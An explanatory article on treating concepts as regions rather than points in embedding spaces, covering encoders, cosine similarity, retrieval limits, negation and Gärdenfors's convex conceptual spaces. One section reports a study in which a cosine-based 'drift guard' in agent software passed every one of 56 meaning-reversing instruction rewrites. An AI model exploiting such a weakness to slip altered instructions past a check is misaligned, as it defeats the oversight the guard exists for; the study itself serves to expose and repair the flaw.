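# Representing Concepts as Regions Rather Than Points in Embedding Spaces

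## Embeddings, similarity and belonging to a concept

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input, such as a word, a sentence or a photograph. The numbers can be read as coordinates, which makes each input a point in a space that usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training places inputs with similar meanings near each other. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that look up documents use this arrangement.

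A concept such as "vehicle" covers an open-ended collection of things, including many that no model has been trained on. A point in an embedding space has a position but no extent, so it cannot by itself separate what falls under the concept from what does not. Some researchers therefore represent a concept as a region, a set of points that stands for everything falling under the concept.

### From an input to a point

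An encoder is the model, or the part of one, that turns an input into an embedding. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open encoder from Google that works in a typical way. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of 512 numbers for each token. The lists then pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each layer adjusts every token's numbers based on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". After the last layer, the model averages the token lists into one, converts that list from 512 numbers to 768, and rescales it so that its length as an arrow from the origin is one. The embedding has 768 numbers whether the text is a three-word query or a ten-page document.

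For images, a separate vision component first divides the picture into patches 16 pixels wide and condenses them into token-like lists of numbers, at most 280 by default. These lists are then processed in the same way as text, and a photograph of a truck and the word "truck" become points in the same space. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same on a larger scale. Its encoder starts from Google's Gemini model, also accepts video and audio, and represents each input with 3,072 numbers.

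### Why similar things end up close together

A network learns these coordinates during training, and much of their arrangement comes from the contexts in which words appear. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* gives the example of a sentence about hiring a pet sitter to feed "my ____". The missing word might well be "dog" or "cat" but is probably not "chair". A network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words does better if it treats "dog" and "cat" alike, so it gives them similar coordinates.

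*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the layout of the points mathematically for the simplest word-embedding models, which learn only from how often each pair of words occurs close together. The layout depends on roughly the logarithm of a ratio: how often two words occur together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. For the names of months, this quantity depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year, and the paper proves that this pattern puts them on a closed loop. The researchers found the loop in word embeddings and also inside large language models. It remained even when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words vary with the time of year and carry the same information.

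Encoders built for comparison get a more direct push, which goes by the name of contrastive training. Each training example pairs a query with a passage that matches it and sets both against passages that do not match. Write s⁺ for the similarity between the query and its match, and s⁻ for its similarity to a non-match. In simplified form, training reduces the quantity

−log [ e^(s⁺/T) / ( e^(s⁺/T) + Σ e^(s⁻/T) ) ]

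where the sum runs over all the non-matches and T is a small constant that controls how heavily the closest wrong answers count. The quantity shrinks when the query moves towards its match and away from the rest. Repeated over an enormous number of examples, this shapes the whole space.

What counts as "near" therefore depends on the training pairs the developers chose. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, points out that a model trained to bring paraphrases together may not put a question close to its correct answer, since the two can use very different words.

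### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of nearness for text is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). Multiplying their matching coordinates gives 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Each arrow has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. The cosine is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, for an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling a to (6, 8) doesn't change the cosine, because the extra length cancels out. The cosine is 1 for two arrows in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles, and −1 for two in opposite directions.

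When every embedding has length one, as in EmbeddingGemma 2, dividing by the lengths changes nothing. Ranking by cosine then gives the same order as ranking by straight-line distance, so points can be described as "near" or "far". The order is more reliable than the cosine value. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) found that a cosine of 0.8 matched an average human similarity rating of 0.763 (out of 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

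### Output embeddings and internal activations

EmbeddingGemma 2 outputs a list of 768 numbers meant to be compared with other such lists. To produce it, the network computes many other numbers, including 512 for every token at every layer. These internal states are the network's activations, and the space in which the states at one layer lie is called the activation space. In the basic definition in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), a network with d neurons has a d-dimensional activation space. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how networks arrive at their outputs, mostly study activation spaces, and mostly in language models built to write text rather than to produce embeddings for search.

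Both kinds of space contain points, and much of the literature uses the word "embedding" for both, but they are trained differently. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares nineteen models and groups them by this difference. Ten were trained contrastively and suit comparison by cosine. The other nine, including BERT and GPT-2, were not trained contrastively, and their vectors are internal token states, either averaged or taken from the last token.

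Angles between vectors can also depend on an arbitrary choice of weights that does not affect the model's behaviour. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) considers the attention mechanism, through which the tokens in a transformer exchange information by matching "query" vectors against "key" vectors. One can distort all the queries and apply a compensating distortion to all the keys without changing the network's outputs, but the angles among the queries will change. This particular distortion has no effect elsewhere in the network. Still, a finding about output embeddings does not automatically hold for activations, or the other way round.

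### Concepts as directions

The most influential idea about activation spaces is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that most later work cites. Suppose a network tracks several features of its input. Each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ, and the network's internal state is the sum

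x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where xᵢ is a number for how strongly feature i is present. The best-known illustration is older and comes from word embeddings: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands close to "queen", as though one fixed step led from male to female.

Researchers have not settled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, call it an "informal idea" and set out to make it precise. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, which holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, which holds that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, including the days of the week, which language models arrange in a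 circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and data for every claim, and their examples show why. One well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear classifier that looked for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead classified pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, which showed that the network had a direction for whose piece it was rather than for its colour.

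Neural networks represent some quantities along curves. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model trained to predict the next picture of a car in a valley. The model's internal states for successive car positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the internal state in a straight line between the points for two positions, the predicted pictures became garbled along the way.

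Where a direction does exist, it supplies an ordering. Projecting a point v onto a direction d, which means computing v · d, gives a single number, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the expectation that this number rises with the presence of the property. With a direction for "heavy", one could line up a feather, a suitcase and a truck. What the direction does not supply is the place in the line where heavy things begin. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, fills the gap with a threshold τ: an object has the attribute when v · d ≥ τ. Real data seldom split so cleanly, so Xiong also gives a graded version,

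membership = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(v · d − τ)))

which equals one half exactly at the threshold and climbs towards 1 above it. The constant α sets how abrupt the change is. In both versions τ is a separate piece of information, and somebody has to get it from somewhere.

### Four questions and one picture

It helps to distinguish similarity, membership, boundaries and containment. Similarity is how alike two things are, such as a van and a truck, and cosine can measure it without reference to any concept. Membership is whether, or to what degree, a thing falls under a concept, such as whether the van is a car. A concept's boundary separates its members from everything else, including things nobody has encountered yet. Containment is whether one concept falls entirely within another, such as whether every car is a vehicle.

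In a two-dimensional embedding, the region for "vehicle" could be a rectangle from x = 1 to x = 9 and from y = 1 to y = 7. The region for "car" could be a disc of radius 2 centred at (4, 4), which lies inside the rectangle. A region's boundary is the surface that separates it from the rest of the space, which in two dimensions is the outline of the shape. A van at (7, 5) is about 3.2 units from the centre of the disc, so it is outside "car" but inside "vehicle". A garden shed at (10, 5) is outside both.

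The disc for "car" lies entirely within the rectangle for "vehicle", a relation called containment. Every point in "car" is therefore also in "vehicle", but a point in "vehicle" need not be in "car".

Extending the rectangle's left edge up and down without end gives the line x = 1. All the points on one side of such a flat boundary form a half-space. The half-space to the right of this line, x ≥ 1, is defined by a direction (rightwards) and a threshold (1), as in Xiong's test for an attribute. The rectangle is the area shared by four half-spaces: x ≥ 1, x ≤ 9, y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 7.

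A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Discs, rectangles and half-spaces are convex, and so is the overlap of any convex regions. A ring is not, because a line from one side to the other crosses the hole. The loop of months is an example from real data. The point halfway between January and July is in the middle of the loop, where there is no month. A region that follows the loop closely is therefore not convex, and filling in the middle to make it convex would include points that don't represent any month.

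These definitions also work in more than two dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the outlines become surfaces that nobody can draw, but the tests use the same arithmetic on longer lists of numbers.

### Deleting "my old build files"

The distinctions start to matter when software acts on a concept instead of searching with it. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to delete "my old build files". The programmer means files that a compiler generated from source code and can generate again at any time.

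The agent could embed the phrase and a short description of every file, then rank the files by cosine similarity. Compiled output from last year would probably rank near the top, but so might the build script, which a person wrote and no compiler can restore. Some file would rank first even on a machine with no build files. This is harmless in a search, because the programmer picks from the list. An agent that deletes files has to decide whether each one belongs to the concept.

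"Old" needs a cut-off, which the programmer did not give. "My" excludes a colleague's output in the same shared folder, however closely it resembles the programmer's own. The agent can save time by removing the folder in one command only if everything in it fits the programmer's description, which is a question of containment. Deleting too much is also worse than deleting too little, because a leftover build file only takes up some disk space, whereas a deleted script may be gone for good.

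## Why nearness does not settle membership

The agent that sorts build files could use a cutoff in its ranking to decide which files to delete. For example, it could delete every file whose description has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with "my old build files". This rule already uses a region, because a point and a cutoff mark off part of the space. But the region always has the same shape, and the phrase's embedding does not determine how large the region is.

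### What a point and a cutoff can express

Call the point c and the cutoff r. The rule admits every x with

|x − c| ≤ r

which is a disc in two dimensions and a ball in more. When all embeddings have length one, they lie on the surface of a sphere, and the ball cuts a round cap out of that surface, much as the Arctic Circle does on a globe. A cosine cutoff gives the same cap, since |x − c|² = 2 − 2 cos(x, c) for such embeddings. A cosine of at least 0.8 therefore means a distance of at most √0.4, or about 0.63. The encoder supplies c. Somebody has to supply r, usually by calibrating it on examples.

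Suppose a concept fills the rectangle from −5 to 5 across and from −1 to 1 up. The point (4, 0) is inside the concept and 4 units from the centre, while (0, 1.5) is outside it but only 1.5 units from the centre. A distance cutoff of 4 or more includes both points, a cutoff below 1.5 excludes both, and any cutoff in between includes only (0, 1.5), the point outside the concept. The largest disc around the centre that stays inside the rectangle has radius 1 and covers about 16% of the rectangle. The smallest disc that covers the whole rectangle has a radius of about 5.1, and three quarters of that disc lies outside the concept.

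If a concept has members at (4, 0) and (−4, 0) and non-members at (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5), no disc can contain both members and exclude both non-members, wherever its centre is. For any centre c, the squared distances to the members average |c|² + 16, and those to the non-members average |c|² + 2.25. A disc of radius r that contains both members must have r² of at least |c|² + 16. The average for the non-members is smaller than that, so at least one of them is inside too.

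Statisticians measure the flexibility of a family of shapes by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that can be arranged so that shapes in the family can isolate every subset of them. For balls in d dimensions it is d + 1, a standard result that *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) uses in its proofs. In the plane it is three, so any four points include some subset that no disc can isolate. In 768 dimensions it is 769, but a ball still has to extend equally far in every direction.

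Most concepts are wide in some respects and narrow in others. A build file can be of any size, in any programming language and from any project, but a compiler must have produced it. Similarly, a wide rectangle centered on the origin can contain (4, 0) but not (0, 1.5), even though (0, 1.5) is nearer the center. Dividing every horizontal coordinate by 5 would move (4, 0) to (0.8, 0) and leave (0, 1.5) in place, so a distance cutoff of 1 would classify both correctly. But this would also distort every other concept in the space, including any that is narrow from left to right. Comparing distances to the prototypes, or central examples, of rival concepts is not enough either, unless somebody has listed the rivals.

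### Similarity has no direction

The concept "vehicle" contains "car", but not the reverse, whereas the cosine similarity between their embeddings is the same in either order. A value of 0.85 is therefore consistent with "car" being inside "vehicle", "vehicle" being inside "car", or neither containing the other, as with "car" and "van".

Human judgements of similarity do have a direction. The psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Features of Similarity* (1977), asked people to compare pairs of countries and found that they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. He explained this by treating each thing as a set of features. If a has the features A and b has the features B, the similarity of a to b is

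s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where f measures how prominent a group of features is. The first term rewards what the two share, the second subtracts what only a has, and the third subtracts what only b has. When α is larger than β, the thing that comes first in the comparison loses more for its own distinctive features. Tversky's participants knew more about China, so comparisons that started from China lost more. No distance can behave this way, because the distance from a to b is by definition the distance from b to a.

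Containment is a stricter relation than the likeness in Tversky's case, but it needs a direction for the same reason. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) defines a directional measure of how far a set S is from the closest subset of a set T, which is zero exactly when T contains S. The measure from {car, van} to {car, van, ferry} is zero, but the measure in the other direction is positive because the ferry has no counterpart. The measure needs something with members on both sides, and containment has no meaning between two single points because neither can contain the other.

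Concepts also differ in breadth. "Vehicle" covers ferries, bicycles and forklifts, some of which will lie far from the word's embedding, while "four-door electric hatchback" covers things that are nearly alike. A distance cutoff loose enough to include ferries in "vehicle" would also include estate cars and petrol models in "four-door electric hatchback", and one strict enough to exclude those cars would exclude ferries from "vehicle". Each concept needs its own cutoff, but the two embeddings, as single points, do not indicate which concept is broader.

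### How many groups of items a query can pick out

So far the points have stayed fixed while the cutoff changed. A different encoder would move the points, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on how far any encoder can arrange them so that every concept forms a round region.

They consider n documents and a query, all with embeddings of length one, and score each document by its inner product with the query. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents, some query gives all k of them scores at least 2γ above all the rest. Then the number of dimensions d has to satisfy

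d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof bounds the number of queries that fit in the space. Two different sets need two different queries. Some document is only in the first set and another is only in the second, and the two queries must rank this pair in opposite orders, each by a clear gap. The queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d queries fit.

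With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. Neither EmbeddingGemma 2, with 768 dimensions, nor Gemini Embedding 2, with 3,072, could return every set of a thousand at that margin. The bound allows each query its own cutoff. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* proves in an appendix that, if margins are ignored, one extra dimension is enough to use the same cutoff for all queries. In effect, the extra coordinate stores each query's original cutoff.

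"Every set" is a severe requirement, though, because most sets of a thousand documents are arbitrary mixtures that nobody would ask for, not concepts. The theorem shows that some groups must be impossible to retrieve, but Weller and colleagues say they can't predict which ones.

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test whether ordinary requests cause problems. It has 50,000 short invented profiles, such as one of a Jon Durben who likes quokkas and apples, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes quokkas?". Each query has exactly two correct profiles. The researchers wanted nearly every pair of relevant profiles to be the answer to a query, so they used just 46 profiles for the correct answers, which form 1,035 pairs.

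The scores below give the percentage of correct profiles that each system placed among its top 2 or its top 100.

| System | Type | Top 2 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | one embedding per text | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embedding | one embedding per text | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | one embedding per text | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one embedding per token | 23.1 | 54.8 |
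| BM25 | keyword matching | 85.7 | 93.6 |

The embedding models were among the best available in 2025. Keyword-matching methods such as BM25 suit the task because the query and the right profiles share a word. When the researchers replaced the items in a small version of the dataset with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90%, below the scores of most of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read the texts, received the 46 relevant profiles and all 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly.

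The table does not demonstrate the theorem. For pairs among 46 documents at γ = 0.1, the bound is only three dimensions. When Weller and colleagues optimised the points directly, without text or an encoder, 12 dimensions were enough to make every pair retrievable. Encoders with thousands of dimensions still failed on the 46-profile version, where the best put 54% of the correct profiles in its top 2. The researchers take this to suggest other weaknesses.

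### Is the space too small, or the encoder too weak?

Several groups have since argued that the space has plenty of room. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, showed that 2k dimensions are enough to pick out every set of up to k items by inner product, however many items there are. Their construction gives each item a number t and places it at (t, t², t³, …, t^(2k)). To pick out two items with numbers a and b, use the score

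−(t − a)²(t − b)²

which is zero for those two and negative for everything else. Multiplied out, this is a constant plus fixed multiples of t, t², t³ and t⁴, so a query vector in four dimensions can compute it. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, drew on an older result of the same kind, which gives 2k + 1 dimensions, to argue that dimension alone cannot explain the LIMIT scores.

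However, the gaps between scores can be tiny. If 100 items are placed at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the query is for the items at 0.50 and 0.51, both score zero and their neighbour at 0.52 scores −0.00000004. Rounding the numbers, or changing a word in a document, could easily change their order. Weller and colleagues' theorem excludes such arrangements by requiring a margin, so its bound grows with the number of documents, while Wang and colleagues' does not.

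Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the widest achievable gap, or margin, for sets of k items is about 1/(2√k). Reaching a margin of that order takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. Growing the collection from a million documents to a billion therefore adds relatively little to the requirement, but growing the sets from ten items to a thousand multiplies it many times over. This favours search, where people want a few results, over broad concepts, which can have thousands of members. However, the requirement applies to picking out arbitrary sets, so a broad concept with a coherent position in the space may need far fewer dimensions.

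If the embedding space has enough room, the encoder may be the problem. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They froze the document embeddings and calculated, for each query, a vector that ranked the known correct documents as high as possible. Across 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors recovered at least 95% of the correct documents in nearly every case. The vectors that actual encoders produced rarely recovered more than 50% and often recovered less than 25%. Extra training did not close the gap. After training on part of LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct profiles for new queries, even though it had seen all 46 profiles during training. A model that keeps one embedding per token found 99.8%.

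Wikum and colleagues' 95% result shows that a suitable query vector exists, which is a much weaker finding than that the documents' positions reflect the concept. With 768 or more coordinates to adjust, one can often separate a handful of documents from the rest even if those documents have nothing in common. The result does weaken the idea that too few dimensions caused the poor scores.

Single embeddings can still have too few dimensions for some tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of retrieval tasks for which single embeddings need exponential size to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, while several embeddings per text need only polynomial size. On their benchmark, ANDOR, leading single-embedding models did poorly and barely improved with training. The number of dimensions therefore limits what single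 embeddings can represent, but this limit is probably minor for most everyday concepts.

### Negation

An encoder can also place sentences with opposite meanings close together. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example of the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters judged a paraphrase to be almost equivalent to it, but eight of the nine encoders in the example placed the original closer to its negation than to the paraphrase. The ninth gave a tie. One of the eight, bge-base, scored the paraphrase's similarity to the original at 0.88 and the negation's at 0.96.

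Among the pairs that people had rated most alike, Cao's eight general-purpose encoders put the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time on average. For pairs rated only roughly equivalent, they did so about half the time. The encoders in effect treated "the horse is not white" as a loose paraphrase of "the horse is white". That is sensible for a search engine, since both sentences are about the horse's colour, but it can cause serious errors in deciding whether a statement or an action falls under a concept.

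Cao then gave more weight to the coordinates that helped tell paraphrases from negations, leaving the encoders unchanged. This is the same kind of squeeze that made the rectangle fit a disc. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms and offers three candidates, reweighting with 200 training examples raised the eight encoders' average accuracy from 59% to 74%. The embeddings therefore already contained some information about negation, but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little weight.

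### Cosine cutoffs in agent software

Developers use cosine cutoffs to make decisions inside AI agents. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined several. One filter discards a document as redundant if its cosine with another reaches 0.95. A grader accepts an answer as correct at 0.8. A "drift guard" in one production system compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60.

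Frias tested the drift guard on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none of them. All 56 scored above 0.83. One, which changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, scored 0.96. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. A stricter cutoff would not have fixed this, because faithful and unfaithful rewrites had much the same range of scores. Changing "must" to "should" and altering quantities produced some of the worst results, and these changes were harder to detect than plain negation.

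This is partly because people can usually reverse an instruction by changing one or two words, while restating it faithfully in new language means replacing most of them. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6%. If cosine similarity responds mainly to wording, reversals will score higher than faithful restatements.

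To separate the two influences, Frias had an AI model generate four variants of each original:

- same meaning, similar wording
- same meaning, different wording
- opposite meaning, similar wording
- opposite meaning, different wording

Frias ran 80 pairs, built from 10 originals for each of two tasks, through nine encoder configurations. All nine responded strongly to wording. Frias then applied five cutoffs taken from real software and vendors' recommendations, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on same-meaning and opposite-meaning pairs. Random guessing would score 0.5. Over all 90 combinations of encoder, cutoff and task, the median was 0.525 and the best was 0.70.

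The design also casts doubt on some of the evidence that encoders fail to detect negation. Tests often compare a reversal in nearly the same words with a paraphrase in different words, as Cao's polar bear example does, so they confound meaning with wording. When Frias imitated that kind of test, nearly every reversal scored as more similar to the original than nearly every faithful restatement did. But with wording held constant, reversals moved the embedding further than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

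Some encoders did well on this fairer comparison. Frias reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal. Chance is 0.5, a perfect score is 1, and the measure does not depend on a cutoff. The two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 on reversals and paraphrases with similarly high word overlap. The production system's encoder stayed around chance in the balanced test.

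So the better encoders do register the reversal, but a single cutoff detects it poorly. The best cutoff for pairs with similar wording differed from the best one for pairs with different wording by a median of 0.26, and a deployed check does not account for this difference. Frias tried two obvious repairs. Swapping in one of the strongest encoders left the guard's balanced accuracy at 0.43 on separately written texts. A rule that combined cosine with word overlap reached 0.75 on the drift guard's first set of texts but only 0.53 on the separately written ones.

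The study is small. Each combination of meaning and wording has only 10 pairs per task, one annotator supplied the labels, and a single AI model generated the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The exact figures could change considerably with more data, especially 0.79 to 0.90, which is based on very few pairs. The drift guard's failure is harder to attribute to chance, since it missed all 56 cases.

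### What a different shape could repair

A region with its own shape and size would directly represent the rectangle, the different breadths of "vehicle" and "hatchback", and containment. The difficulty with all three comes from using a point and a distance, however good the encoder is.

A region may be able to separate an instruction from its negation, depending on how far apart the encoder places them. Two unit-length embeddings with a cosine of 0.96 are still about 0.28 apart, and a boundary can pass between them. If changing "withhold" to "administer" shifts embeddings in a fairly consistent direction, a flat boundary across that direction could separate instructions that a ball would group together. Cao's reweighting gives some reason to hope so. Frias tested only cosine scores, not other boundaries, so even the production encoder, which was at chance by cosine, may capture differences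 that those scores miss. But at 0.9997, the highest score among the 56 altered instructions, the distance is only about 0.02. If an encoder gives practically the same embedding to an instruction and its opposite, no region can include one and exclude the other, and a different encoder is needed.

Wikum and colleagues found that the document embeddings often allowed a good separation, but the query embedding was in the wrong place. A ball centred on the embedding of "my old build files" would have the same error. A region fitted to examples of build files might avoid it, because the region would not depend on where the phrase is embedded. It would still need to be tested on files outside the examples, because 768 coordinates can easily separate a few points by accident.

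Membership can depend on facts that the encoder never receives. If file descriptions omit the owner, the programmer's file and a colleague's file can have identical descriptions, and therefore identical embeddings. Neither a different boundary nor a better encoder can then determine whether the file is "mine", so the agent has to look up who owns it.

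## Convex regions in the theory of concepts and in neural networks

If a ball is the wrong shape for most concepts, a convex region is one alternative. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, has argued since 1990 that the concepts people ordinarily use occupy convex regions of a mental space in which similar things lie close together. Unlike a ball, a convex region can be wide in one respect and narrow in another.

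### Conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors set out the theory at length in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). It starts from quality dimensions, which *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* (Gärdenfors and Williams, 2001) describes as the ways people judge stimuli to be similar or different. Colour has three dimensions. Hue runs in a circle through red, yellow, green, blue and violet, saturation is the colour's intensity, and brightness goes from black to white. A shade is a point with a value on each dimension, and "red" is a region containing many such points.

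These three dimensions belong together, because nothing can have a hue without also having a brightness. Gärdenfors calls such a group a domain. A property such as "red" needs only one domain, but a concept such as "apple" combines regions from several, including colour, shape, taste and texture. The concept also includes weights for how much each domain matters and information about which regions tend to occur together.

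A conceptual space differs from an embedding space. Researchers usually construct a conceptual space from people's judgements of similarity and try to give each dimension a meaning, whereas an encoder learns its coordinates during training, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own. Convexity in people's concepts is therefore a reason to look for convexity in networks, but it isn't evidence that networks have it.

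The theory's convexity claim covers only natural concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented an unnatural one, "grue", for things that are green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. If time runs along one axis and hue along the other, "grue" fills two separate blocks. A straight line from a green thing ten years before the date to a blue thing one year after it is already most of the way to blue a year before the date. A nearly blue thing at that time is not grue, so the concept is not convex.

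Convexity would make concepts easier to learn and use. No two situations are exactly alike, so a learner has to extend what it knows to new cases. If "red" is convex, somebody who has seen a pale red and a deep red can treat every shade in between as red. Gärdenfors also uses prototypes to argue that convexity helps people learn concepts from a few examples and agree on what words mean.

### Prototypes and Voronoi cells

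Suppose every concept has a prototype, and people classify each new thing under the concept whose prototype is nearest. This divides the space into cells, one for each prototype, in a pattern known as a Voronoi tessellation. With prototypes p₁, p₂ and so on, the cell of pᵢ contains every point x for which

|x − pᵢ| ≤ |x − pⱼ| for every other prototype pⱼ

Squaring both sides and cancelling |x|², which appears on both, leaves

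2x · (pⱼ − pᵢ) ≤ |pⱼ|² − |pᵢ|²

This is a half-space, with pⱼ − pᵢ as its direction and a fixed number as its threshold. The cell is the intersection of one such half-space for each rival pⱼ, so it is convex.

For example, if the prototype for "car" is at (0, 0), "van" at (4, 0) and "bicycle" at (0, 6), the boundary between car and van is the line x = 2, and the boundary between car and bicycle is the line y = 3. The cell for "car" contains every point with x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3.

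A person who remembers the three prototypes can work out all the regions without storing their boundaries. Learning also requires only a few examples, because their average can serve as a prototype. If new examples move the average car from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the boundary with "van" moves from x = 2 to x = 2.5, while the line separating vans from bicycles doesn't change.

The same cells appear in a simple model of communication by the linguists Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij. A speaker sees a colour and says one of a fixed set of words, and a listener chooses a colour in response. Both score higher the closer the listener's choice is to the original. If the listener has settled on one colour for each word, the speaker's best choice is the word whose colour is nearest to the one they saw. The words then divide the colour space into Voronoi cells, without either player needing to know the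 other's boundaries.

Convexity still leaves too many candidates for natural concepts, because any set of points, however arbitrary, generates convex cells. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, therefore also require natural concepts to be the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. A good design has few enough concepts to remember but enough to be informative, and its prototypes are easy to tell apart.

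### "And", "or" and "not"

Combining concepts with "and" preserves convexity. If two points lie in both of two convex regions, the line segment between them lies in each region, and so in their overlap. For example, if "mine", "old" and "build file" are convex regions of the same space, so is "my old build files".

Joining convex concepts with "or" can produce a concept that isn't convex. One example is the concept of files that are more than two years old or larger than two gigabytes. A three-year-old empty file qualifies, and so does a new three-gigabyte file. The point halfway between them is a 1.5-gigabyte file that is a year and a half old, which meets neither condition.

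Negation can also produce non-convex regions. The region outside a disc is non-convex, because a line between points on opposite sides of the disc passes through it. "Not heavy" is still convex if "heavy" is a half-space, but the exception in an instruction such as "delete the build files, except those from the last release" can leave a hole in the middle of a convex region. An agent may therefore need several convex regions to represent one instruction, even if every word in it corresponds to a convex region.

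### The case against convexity

The philosopher José Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2016), argued that Gärdenfors's reasons don't establish convexity. Prototypes only require a region to be star-shaped, which is a weaker property. A region is star-shaped if it has some central point that can be joined to every other point in the region by a straight line that stays inside. A five-pointed star is star-shaped but not convex, since a line between two neighbouring tips leaves it.

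Hernández-Conde shows that nearest-prototype regions have at least this weaker property. Suppose P is the nearest prototype to an object O. A ball around O that just reaches P then has no other prototype inside it. For any point A between O and P, the smaller ball around A that just reaches P fits within the larger one, so P is also the nearest prototype to A. The line from O to P therefore stays in the region, but this proof does not cover lines between two objects that both lie away from P. Facts about memory and learning do not support convexity either, since a person can store prototypes and compare distances to them whether or not the resulting regions are convex.

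The Voronoi cells were convex because the example used straight-line distance. Psychologists use a wider family of distances,

d(a, b) = ( |a₁ − b₁|^p + |a₂ − b₂|^p + … )^(1/p)

in which p = 2 gives straight-line, or Euclidean, distance and p = 1 gives city-block distance, the length of a walk along a grid of streets. With city-block distance, put one prototype at (0, 0) and another at (8, 4). The point (1, 10) is 11 from the first prototype and 13 from the second, and (5, 0) is 5 from the first and 7 from the second. Both belong with the first. But (3, 5), halfway between them, is 8 from the first and only 6 from the second, so the first cell is not convex.

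Euclidean distance tends to fit people's judgements better for dimensions that belong together, like those of colour, while city-block distance tends to fit better for separable ones. The fit isn't exact, though. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment in which the best value of p for dimensions that belong together was 1.7, which is close to the Euclidean value of 2 but can still bend the boundaries enough to make regions non-convex. He adds that the communication argument doesn't help here because Jäger's model assumes Euclidean distance.

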